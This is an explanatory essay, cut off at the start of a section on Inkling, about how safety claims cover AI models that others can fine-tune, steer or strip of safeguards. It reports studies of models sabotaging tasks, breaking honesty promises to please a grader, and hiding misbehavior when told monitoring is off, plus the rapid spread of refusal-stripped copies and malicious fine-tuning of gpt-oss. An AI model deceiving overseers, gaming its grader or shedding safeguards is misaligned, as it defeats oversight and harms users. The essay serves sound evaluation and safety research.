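# Safety claims about AI models that can be modified after release

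## What is a propensity claim, and why do evaluators test modified models?

A propensity claim is a statement that an AI model does not behave in a named harmful way, or rarely does, under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that its coding assistant does not sabotage the software it works on. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rely on such claims once a model could do serious damage if it acted badly. To test a claim, evaluators give the model tasks and observe its behavior. They also alter copies of the model, by training them further or interfering with their internal computation, and usually treat the copies' behavior as evidence about the original. But many companies release models in forms that customers, or anyone, can alter, which makes it less clear which models the developer's claim covers.

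### Capability and propensity

A propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, whereas a capability is what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) counts biases, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and norm-breaking among the propensities. In the standard model from test theory, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is its capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the probability of success, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For propensities, the paper therefore multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), and rescales the product to peak at 1. Success is likely only when the tendency, now θ, lies between a lower limit L and an upper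 limit U. For example, suppose a system is offered $10 for certain, $30 at even odds or $500 at one chance in a hundred. A reckless system takes the $500 bet and an overcautious one takes the $10, though the $30 bet pays the most on average. For sabotage, only the upper limit matters, because having too little tendency to sabotage is not a failure.

In one set of experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. A capability score by itself is therefore not enough to predict what a system will do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends the word "propensity" partly because it is less loaded than "alignment", the usual term for whether a model's goals match the ones its developers intended.

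### The claim inside a safety case

A propensity claim is normally one step in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into the argument, the evidence, the objective (that the system is safe enough) and the scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid). Modification after release causes the most difficulty for scope. If a model cannot do the harm, the argument can rest on that inability. If it can, the argument needs another basis. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes one option, which is to argue that the system will not of its own accord pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI developers have approached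 safety cases so far, and holds that the argument should run from development through to the period after deployment.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with realistic coding tools. The tasks included producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the models could deliberately do each task badly. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of the flagged transcripts and judged all of those to be false alarms.

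The finding covers only particular tasks and tools, and one of the four models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which may not behave exactly like the version customers later received. The unmodified model is the exact model tested, with its weights and settings. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that, even for that model, they could have missed a tendency to sabotage if it appeared only when the model was highly confident of not being caught, or only in response to a trigger absent from the scenarios.

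### Ways of changing a model

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. When the model runs, it takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and transforms them layer by layer into intermediate numbers, called activations. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

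Fine-tuning changes a finished model's parameters, or weights, by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, meaning weights the developer has made available for download. Some developers instead sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends the data, the developer trains the model on its servers, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights.

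Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The trainer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it, so the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction holds 131,072, less than one percent of that. The user can attach or remove the correction as needed.

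Activation steering modifies a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model runs, the operator adds a chosen direction v to the activations h at some layer, giving h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original behavior.

A variant is any model made by changing the unmodified model's weights or activations. The reachable set consists of the unmodified model and every variant that someone could produce under the actual terms of release.

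In prefilling, a person writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This can change the output a lot, but it does not create a variant of the model, because prefilling is a kind of input that does not alter the weights or interfere with the computation. A claim about the unmodified model should therefore already cover prefilling wherever users have access to it.

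### Why prompting alone is a weak search

Most safety testing changes only the input. Testers write prompts, or run programs that search for them, and record the worst response. There are too many possible prompts to test them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe.

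Write X for the set of all possible inputs, T for the ones that testers tried, and h(x) for how harmful the response to input x is. Then

max of h over T ≤ max of h over X.

The worst behavior that testers find is a lower bound on the worst behavior there is. A test report contains only this lower bound, but a safety claim depends on the actual worst case. More testing can only raise the bound, and the results don't show how far below the worst case it remains.

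Misbehavior is harder to detect in testing when it depends on a rare cue. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes an earlier result in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared. The model then showed broader misbehavior, but only when the trigger was present, so a tester who never typed the trigger would have missed it.

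### Tampering as a test

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should stress a language model harder than its users will, just as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. Evaluators can do this by altering the model's activations or weights, then examining its outputs.

Their main experiment tested unlearning, a family of training methods meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They took eight snapshots from each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. A second experiment used nine existing models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They tested both sets with eleven elicitation attacks, five that changed only the prompt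 and six that changed the model.

Every unlearning method failed against at least one attack. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The method that best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping the model useful cut this to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who used prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

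For a developer who keeps the weights private, the more pressing question is whether tampering results help predict how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried yet. Che and colleagues used five prompt attacks as stand-ins for these, since none of the attacked models had trained against them. The success of perturbing a model's activations, pruning it (deleting some of its weights) or fine-tuning it on harmless text correlated with the success of the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning on material from the suppressed subject tended to overestimate that success, and the stronger of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a private prompt attack, which part of the research team never saw. The correlations were weaker for this attack, though the success of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still tracked its success, and fine-tuning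 matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks, which gives some reason to expect a connection, since many of the attacks may exploit the same few weaknesses.

Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts on the nine off-the-shelf models, but with so few models, tampering showed no clear correlation with the five prompt attacks.

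These results give an evaluator more reason for confidence in a model that has withstood fine-tuning than in one that has withstood only prompts. But prompts can sometimes do better than fine-tuning, as the AISI attack did on five of the 65 models. All 65 were derived from one model with eight billion parameters, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent trials would. The experiments also measured only suppressed knowledge and compliance with harmful requests, both of which concern what a model produces when asked. It is plausible that the results extend to sabotage nobody asked for, but this has not been tested.

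The inequality above holds for modifications as it does for inputs: evaluators try only a few, so the worst result they find is a lower bound on the worst possible. One unlearning method, TAR, held up against eight of nine fine-tuning attacks but lost more than ten percentage points under the ninth. An evaluator who had run only the other eight would have reported that the model was robust. (The TAR models were barely fluent, so their robustness was of little use anyway.) All nine attacks were small, with at most 16 training steps each, and someone with more data, money or patience might elicit more capability.

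### From the variant back to the original

In the evidential use of a variant, evaluators treat the modified model's misbehavior as a sign of what the unmodified model is disposed to do. They usually reason that if a model misbehaves after a small modification that did not teach it to misbehave, the disposition was probably there before, and the modification removed whatever kept it from showing.

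*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to measure whether a model pursues the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. If the prompt had simply stated the grader's preference, the model might have disbelieved it, or recognized a test and acted accordingly. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late snapshot from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model,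 taken without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training to look for concealed misbehavior. They instructed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to play a sales assistant with a hidden goal that it should pursue only when nobody was watching. When given a notice that monitoring was off, the model withheld an unfavorable cancellation policy from customers in 11% of runs. Fine-tuning it on documents that made the notice credible raised that rate to 90%. With monitoring on, the rate rose from 3% to 14%. The researchers supplied the hidden goal because none of the 13 open models they first examined concealed misbehavior in this way unprompted.

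The standard objection, which has evidence behind it, is that the modification may have created the behavior it seems to reveal. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, which fits a side effect of training better than a disposition that such models generally share. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that even benign text from human writers made GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps. The o3 experiment shows a shift in the other direction, with both copies of the early snapshot breaking their promise less often than the untouched model did. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because honesty came up so often in all the documents. Since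 the training changed both copies, only the difference between them is evidence about the grader.

Evaluators answer the objection with comparisons. Haroen and colleagues repeated their test on a version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to seek reward, so that the bad tendency sat in the weights. Its rate of misbehavior without monitoring rose from 9% to 33%. They then ran four controls:

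- The same procedure, applied to the ordinary GPT OSS 120B, produced no effect.
- On unrelated tests of misbehavior, the fine-tuned model did no worse than before.
- Fine-tuning on unrelated documents did not raise misbehavior significantly.
- The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning gave honesty as the main motive for behaving well did not fall significantly.

The null result on the ordinary model is the strongest evidence against a changed propensity, because training that created misbehavior from nothing should have created it there too. Haroen and colleagues conclude that at most a minority of the effect came from such a change. They concede that they cannot fully rule one out, especially one that appears only when the notice is present. They also treat their figures as lower bounds and warn that finding no misbehavior would not prove that the model lacks the propensity,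 since the documents may have failed to convince it. Positive results from variants can therefore be disputed, and negative results are only weak evidence.

Testing a variant can reveal something about the original model. If customers can make and use the same variant, its misbehavior also matters in itself, whether the modification revealed a tendency that was already there or created a new one.

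## When does a modified model's misbehavior count in its own right?

In the direct use of a variant, people treat its misbehavior as a failure of the deployed system, because anyone with access to the release can make the same variant. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A safety claim offered in support of a release concerns the systems that will act in the world as a result of it.
2. Some releases let people modify the model.
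3. People put the resulting variants to work.
4. The variants' misbehavior therefore bears on the claim, whether or not it reveals anything about the original model.

Even if a developer could prove that the unmodified model had no hidden tendency to cause harm, the conclusion would still follow.

Developers are most likely to dispute premise 1. A developer can reply that its claim covered only the model it tested. That claim is coherent and may well be true, but it is only part of what the people approving the release need to know, because they also have to consider what is likely to happen afterwards.

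### The systems that a claim is about

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They rated DeepMind's stealth tests as moderate evidence of how the model performs on the test tasks, but only weak evidence of its abilities in deployment.

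A tested system and a deployed one can differ even if their weights are the same. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a model's output depends on whether people use it through the programming interface or the consumer product, and on whether it can search the web. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries and stable designs. AI systems lack both, and their risks change with fine-tuning, the setting, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

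Some arguments about AI risk assume that no such change occurs. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* considers only "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. It suggests that developers can treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed intervals if the AI software is secure. A developer that hosts its own model could test it in each interval. But once a developer publishes the weights, nobody has a complete list of the models in use, so nobody can test them all.

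There is good evidence that people make variants. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for small open-weight models with many derivatives. It found versions fine-tuned for coding, cybersecurity and other tasks, versions trained on harmful data, and versions altered so that they no longer refused requests. The paper selected publicly documented models by hand, so its sample cannot show how common each type is. An upload also shows only that someone made a variant, whereas premise 3 requires someone to use it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that many real applications run on adapted models rather than default ones.

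### Why an evaluation does not carry over to derivatives

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, apply this reasoning to open weights. A developer evaluates a model, A, and publishes its weights. Other people then fine-tune A, remove its safeguards, merge it with other models, store its weights at lower precision to save computing power, or build an agent around it. They upload these derivatives, A₁ to Aₙ, and others modify those in turn. Nothing ensures that anyone evaluates a derivative before people use it, and the developer receives no information back. Toh and Jain conclude that the evaluation of A does not transfer to its derivatives, and that the gap between what was tested and what is in use widens with every generation.

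They ran no experiments of their own, and their evidence on removing safeguards comes from five studies from 2023. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. A third group removed protections from OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's fine-tuning service, without having the weights.

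The models are old, but the studies show that a derivative can fail where the original passed, so we can't assume that A's results apply to its derivatives. The studies don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that evaluating the base model provides little information about its derivatives. A copy stored at slightly lower precision may behave almost exactly as A does, in which case the original evaluation is still good evidence. Like the tampering experiments of Che and colleagues, the studies mainly concern compliance with harmful requests, not unprompted sabotage.

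Toh and Jain include agents among the derivatives. Building an agent around a model does not change its weights or internal computation, so it does not create a variant in the sense used here. It changes the conditions of use, which a safety case should state in its scope anyway.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard "Safety Card" that limits the stated safety properties to one release and one checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. The card warns that these properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models, whose makers must supply new evaluations. This warning keeps the developer's claim accurate, but it leaves a derivative model with no safety claim until somebody tests it.

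### The reachable set

Let m₀ be the unmodified model and F the set of modifications that the release allows in practice. Each modification f turns one model into another. The reachable set is

R = { fₙ(… f₂(f₁(m₀)) …) : n ≥ 0, every fᵢ in F }.

When n is zero nobody has changed anything, so m₀ itself belongs to R. If the release allows no modifications, R contains only m₀.

The definition includes sequences of modifications because people modify models that others have already modified, and two changes may cause trouble together when neither would alone. One company might train a coding agent to finish long jobs without asking for approval, and another might then train the modified agent to delete old files more readily. With ten permitted modifications and up to three steps, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 possible sequences. A service that refuses to modify the same copy twice reduces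 this to 11.

Let p(m) be the rate at which model m behaves in the harmful way, and ε the highest rate the developer considers acceptable. A claim about the original model is p(m₀) ≤ ε, and a claim about the whole release is p(m) ≤ ε for every m in R. The claim about the release implies the claim about the original because m₀ is in R, but not vice versa. If people can train the model however they like, the claim about the whole release is trivially false because somebody can train a copy to do harm, so a useful claim must cover a narrower class of models.

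To decide whether a particular variant counts against a safety claim, an evaluator can ask three questions:

- Can someone make the change under the terms as enforced?
- Is anyone likely to make it?
- Does the result operate where the claimed harm could occur?

Feasibility alone determines whether the variant is in R. Likelihood and place of use determine how much its misbehavior matters.

Feasibility depends more on enforcement than on a contract's wording. If a license forbids removing safeguards but the developer cannot detect or prevent it, the variants without safeguards still belong to R. A filter that actually blocks certain training data makes R smaller, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that a fine-tuning service cannot fully protect itself by checking examples one at a time. No terms of release allow theft, so variants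 of stolen weights fall outside R. A developer that worries about theft should assess it separately and assume that the thief can do anything a user of open weights could do.

Whether anyone is likely to make a change depends on what it costs, the skill it takes and the reasons people might have for making it. Developers often estimate this with a red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. They are not more competent than the whole open-source community, though. If they fail to produce a harmful variant, that is fair evidence that lone attackers would fail too, but much weaker evidence that nobody will produce one when the model's weights are public.

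Where a modified model is used matters because the same disposition can be dangerous in one job and harmless in another. A copy disposed to sabotage software cannot do so if it only sorts product reviews into positive and negative. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticizes current testing for mostly examining single prompts and responses, when safety in practice depends on who is using a system and for what purpose. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), red-teaming should imitate the environment in which the model will work. If a release permits modification, that environment includes the changes customers make and the jobs they give to the modified copies.

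These questions have different answers for the experiments in the previous section. Højmark and colleagues started from internal snapshots of o3 that customers could not obtain, so the copies they trained are only evidence about the original. Kimi K2.6's weights are public, so anyone could repeat the fine-tuning that Haroen and colleagues applied to it, and the resulting copy is in the reachable set. However, few people outside research have a reason to train a model on documents that present an invented monitoring notice as trustworthy.

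### Weak evidence and real harm

An invented example shows how much the evidential and direct uses can differ. A developer claims that its assistant rarely gives harmful medical advice. A pharmacy chain fine-tunes a copy on transcripts from its customer service line, and the copy then gives harmful answers to 20% of medical questions.

An evaluator wonders whether the original model has a hidden disposition to give such answers. Before seeing the copy, she put the probability of this at 5%. She thinks that a copy trained in this way would misbehave with probability 0.9 if the original had the disposition. If it did not, she puts the probability at 0.6, because fine-tuning can damage a model that behaved well before. Let H be the hypothesis that the disposition exists and E the copy's misbehavior. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

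P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3%.

The misbehavior barely raises the evaluator's 5% probability that the disposition is present, because it was only 1.5 times as likely with the disposition as without it. For the probability to reach 50%, it would have to be 19 times as likely. Good behavior would have been stronger evidence, cutting the probability to 1.3%. Ten misbehaving copies would raise it to about 75% if each provided independent evidence, but copies of one model trained on similar data do not.

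Meanwhile, the pharmacy's customers receive a harmful answer one time in five. If they ask 1,000 medical questions a day, they get about 200 harmful answers, whether or not H is true. The remedy does depend on H. If the original model has the disposition, the developer's other customers may also be at risk. Otherwise, the developer should look at what the pharmacy's training did.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Barrett and colleagues weighed DeepMind's evidence in the same way, by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used words such as "weak" and "moderate" rather than numbers, because numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the exercise found it valuable but could not directly use its output.

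Fine-tuned copies are usually better evidence about capability. *The elicitation game* tested several ways of bringing out abilities that had been deliberately hidden in models. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked. A little fine-tuning is unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill from nothing, so a copy that displays the skill probably inherited it. In the calculation above, this means replacing the 0.6 with a much smaller number. The inference is weaker if the copy had enough training data to learn the skill afresh. *When can we trust model evaluations?* similarly treats behavioral tests as probably adequate for capabilities, but expects tests of alignment to require an understanding of how the model works internally.

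Direct use avoids this difficulty because the evaluator doesn't need to know where the misbehavior came from, but she does need to measure the copy accurately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that fine-tuned models sometimes produce incoherent text, and that automated judges of harmfulness become unreliable when this happens. Some of the pharmacy copy's 20% could therefore be gibberish that an automated judge marked as harmful. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can substantially alter the measured safety.

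### The same copy under four kinds of release

If the developer sells only the finished model, customers can only send it text and read its replies. R then contains only m₀, and no customer can make the pharmacy's copy. If the developer's own testers make it, they can use Bayes' theorem to raise their probability from 5% to 7.3%, but no user receives the harmful answers. The developer does not need fine-tuning tests to find out how this product behaves, though it may still want them to check for hidden dispositions.

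If the developer offers a fine-tuning service that accepts the pharmacy's transcripts, the copy is then in R, and its 20% rate applies to a product that the developer hosts. The developer should run its tests through the service, with the data filters and training limits switched on, because testers who bypass them will measure copies that no customer can make. The copy stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor it and withdraw it once someone notices the problem.

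A commenter on *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* had worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised to find that fine-tuning on specific tasks was still not the norm in safety testing.

Suppose instead that the developer offers steering but no fine-tuning. Customers can add one preset direction, intended to make the tone warmer, at any strength α from 0 to 2. The pharmacy's fine-tuned copy is now outside R and counts only as evidence. If 20% of the steered model's answers are harmful at α = 2, that result counts directly, because a customer can choose that setting and people will then receive those answers. The same result at α = 5 would not count directly, since no customer can select that strength. The developer can remove the harmful variants from R by lowering the limit on α, without retraining the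 model.

With open weights, people can fine-tune, steer and merge the model in any order, and they decide whether to filter the training data. Tests that rely on the developer's filters are therefore irrelevant. Toh and Jain list things that a host can do and a publisher of weights cannot, including monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. If the pharmacy runs its copy on its own computers, only the pharmacy can withdraw it, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists.

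### Blame and risk

One objection is that the pharmacy is responsible for the harm. It chose the transcripts, trained the copy and deployed it to customers, so it seems unfair to count the result against a developer that released a well-behaved model.

The objection may be right about blame, and the law may well hold the pharmacy partly or wholly responsible. But a safety claim made in support of a release is a prediction, and it is wrong if the harm occurs, whoever is at fault. Someone deciding whether to allow the release needs an estimate of the 200 harmful answers a day before anyone works out who is liable for them.

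Blame can still affect the estimate, because a company that expects to be blamed for its copy has a reason to test it, which may prevent some of the harm. A developer could also claim that copies are safe if customers run a specified set of tests first. It would then need evidence that customers run them.

A better version of the objection concerns how much harm the release adds. If the pharmacy could have fine-tuned a competitor's model with the same result, the total harm might be much the same without the release. The copy's misbehavior shows that a harmful system was built from the released model, but not how much harm the release added. To estimate that, the evaluator must compare the total harm with and without the release.

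### Malicious and benign modifications

Another objection is that some people modify a model in order to do harm with it. If someone trains a copy to write malware and it does so on request, the copy is doing what that person wanted. This is misuse, and it seems to have little to do with the model's own propensities.

This description fits some variants, including the models in the *Safety Direction Adapter* sample that people had intentionally made unsafe. It does not fit the pharmacy, which wanted a better customer service assistant and whose customers asked ordinary questions. A modification is malicious if the person making it wants the harmful behavior, and benign otherwise. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples severely degraded a model's safety. Nobody misused anything in such cases, so classifying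 the harm as misuse would not explain it.

A developer can therefore define a smaller set of modifications, B, that a person with no harmful aim might plausibly make. Let R_B be the set of models that people can reach using only modifications in B. The developer can make its propensity claim about R_B and deal with the remaining variants in a separate argument about misuse, which would cover matters such as how much an attack costs and what attackers could do without the model. A change that both a careless customer and a criminal might make belongs in B, because the resulting model behaves the same way for either of them.

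Dividing the risks this way can leave some uncovered. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories and does not cover a combination of the two. They could not tell whether the safety case was meant to include a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Modified models could create such combinations. For example, a criminal might train a copy to attack one company's network, and the copy might go on to attack others that the criminal never chose. Someone else might download a maliciously sabotaged copy without knowing its history, use it for honest work, and be exposed to the harm.

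A developer that runs the fine-tuning can try to identify malicious jobs. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an auditing agent, a language model with tools, that can read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent then assigns the job a risk level, which is used to classify the fine-tuned model as adversarial or benign. An auditor that judged only the customer's purpose would correctly pass the pharmacy's transcripts, and so would a filter for toxic text. To find the harmful medical advice, the developer has to ask the fine-tuned model medical questions.

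## What can be claimed about a model once its weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer track the copies people make. Its claims about those copies must be based on tests it ran before release and on what people have done with earlier open models.

### Copies without safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Other people often remove this training from open-weight models and publish the altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 models from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards, and another 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. Until late 2025, about 89 newly altered models appeared each month. Then a programmer released a tool that automates the work, and the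 rate rose to about 338 a month.

The figures are rough because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its decisions against human judgment. They also count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same weights. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a National Public Radio report from 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular method of removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts cover different things, but both show rapid growth.

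Altered copies can appear very soon after a release. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its publication, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. He also said people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads. These figures are his own, and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person. But the newspaper's reporters altered Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. A developer should therefore assume that a copy without refusals will exist on the day of release.

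People also build applications with these copies. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended a model without safeguards. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed and at about the time that a service for installing models with a single command matured. 10a Labs infers that use depends more on how easy a model is to install than on how many such models exist. The evidence is mainly the timing, but the inference is also consistent with one easily installed family of models powering 30% of the applications.

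Removing a model from the repository does little once others have copied it. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few accounts could reduce the number of new copies. But existing copies would remain on other accounts and platforms, and on the computers of anyone who had downloaded them.

Most modifications have nothing to do with safeguards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and 16% to models trained further on large amounts of text. It also attributes 7% to models modified at least twice, so the sequences of changes in the definition of the reachable set do occur in practice.

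These counts show that unsafe variants exist and have users, but they are weaker evidence about tendencies other than willingness to comply. A counterterrorism researcher told NPR that some altered models responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which goes further than failing to refuse. That is an anecdote, and it remains unclear how often removing refusals changes a model's other tendencies.

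### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier open releases for reporting only how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, since determined attackers will modify the model. This is the argument for direct use, made here by a developer assessing its own product.

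The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own software for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. They produced three sorts of modified copy:

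- An anti-refusal copy, trained to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
- A biology copy, which also learned to use a web browser more effectively and trained on collections of biology problems, including laboratory protocols with errors to find.
- A cybersecurity copy, trained on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with access to a computer terminal and a browser.

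On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy beat the human expert baseline. But the copy did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a more capable closed model at the time, on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, and lower than o3 on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the copy did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The copy was generally the strongest open model in the comparison, but on most tests at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

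Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The researchers tried other ways of raising the score, but none added more than four percentage points.

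OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that, even with robust fine-tuning, the model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

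These experiments measured the copies' capabilities. They also recorded how often the copies refused, which is a propensity, but mainly to confirm that the anti-refusal training had worked. Wallace and colleagues describe no test of whether a modified copy would deceive its user or sabotage a task without being asked.

### What a test of worst-case capability can establish

Capability is a sensible thing to measure in modified copies, because a claim about it can hold for every variant when a claim about propensity cannot. Write c(m) for how well model m performs a dangerous task and C for the level at which it could cause serious harm. The developer would like to show that

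c(m) < C for every m in R,

where R is the reachable set. If that is true, the variants' dispositions make no difference to this particular harm. This is the inability argument described earlier, applied to a whole release.

A developer can also test the claim reasonably well by trying to add the skill itself. Adding a difficult skill takes expertise, data and computing power, and OpenAI had more of all three than most people who would download gpt-oss. OpenAI's failure to push the model above C is therefore fair evidence that others would fail too. This reasoning doesn't apply to bad tendencies, because an amateur can produce them with few resources and sometimes by accident.

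The result is still only a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons it may be too low, including small training sets, simple tools and the lack of large-scale further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also wait for better training methods and software, which may appear years after the release, because the published weights will still be available.

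A larger limitation is that the argument works only for harms that require rare abilities. A coding agent needs no expertise to delete a customer's files, and the pharmacy's chatbot in the earlier example needed none to give bad medical advice. Any useful assistant can cause such harms, so the developer has to base the safety claim on what the model and its variants tend to do.

OpenAI also made a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This strengthens their favorable conclusion. But total risk can grow even if each release adds little. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the best one available, each improvement is small, but the best available model ends up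 20 points better. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning, and add that even small open models may eventually reach "High". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An inability argument for open weights may therefore not hold for long.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service, released Inkling in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives fine-tuning by other developers as one purpose of publishing the weights, so modified versions are an intended result of the release.

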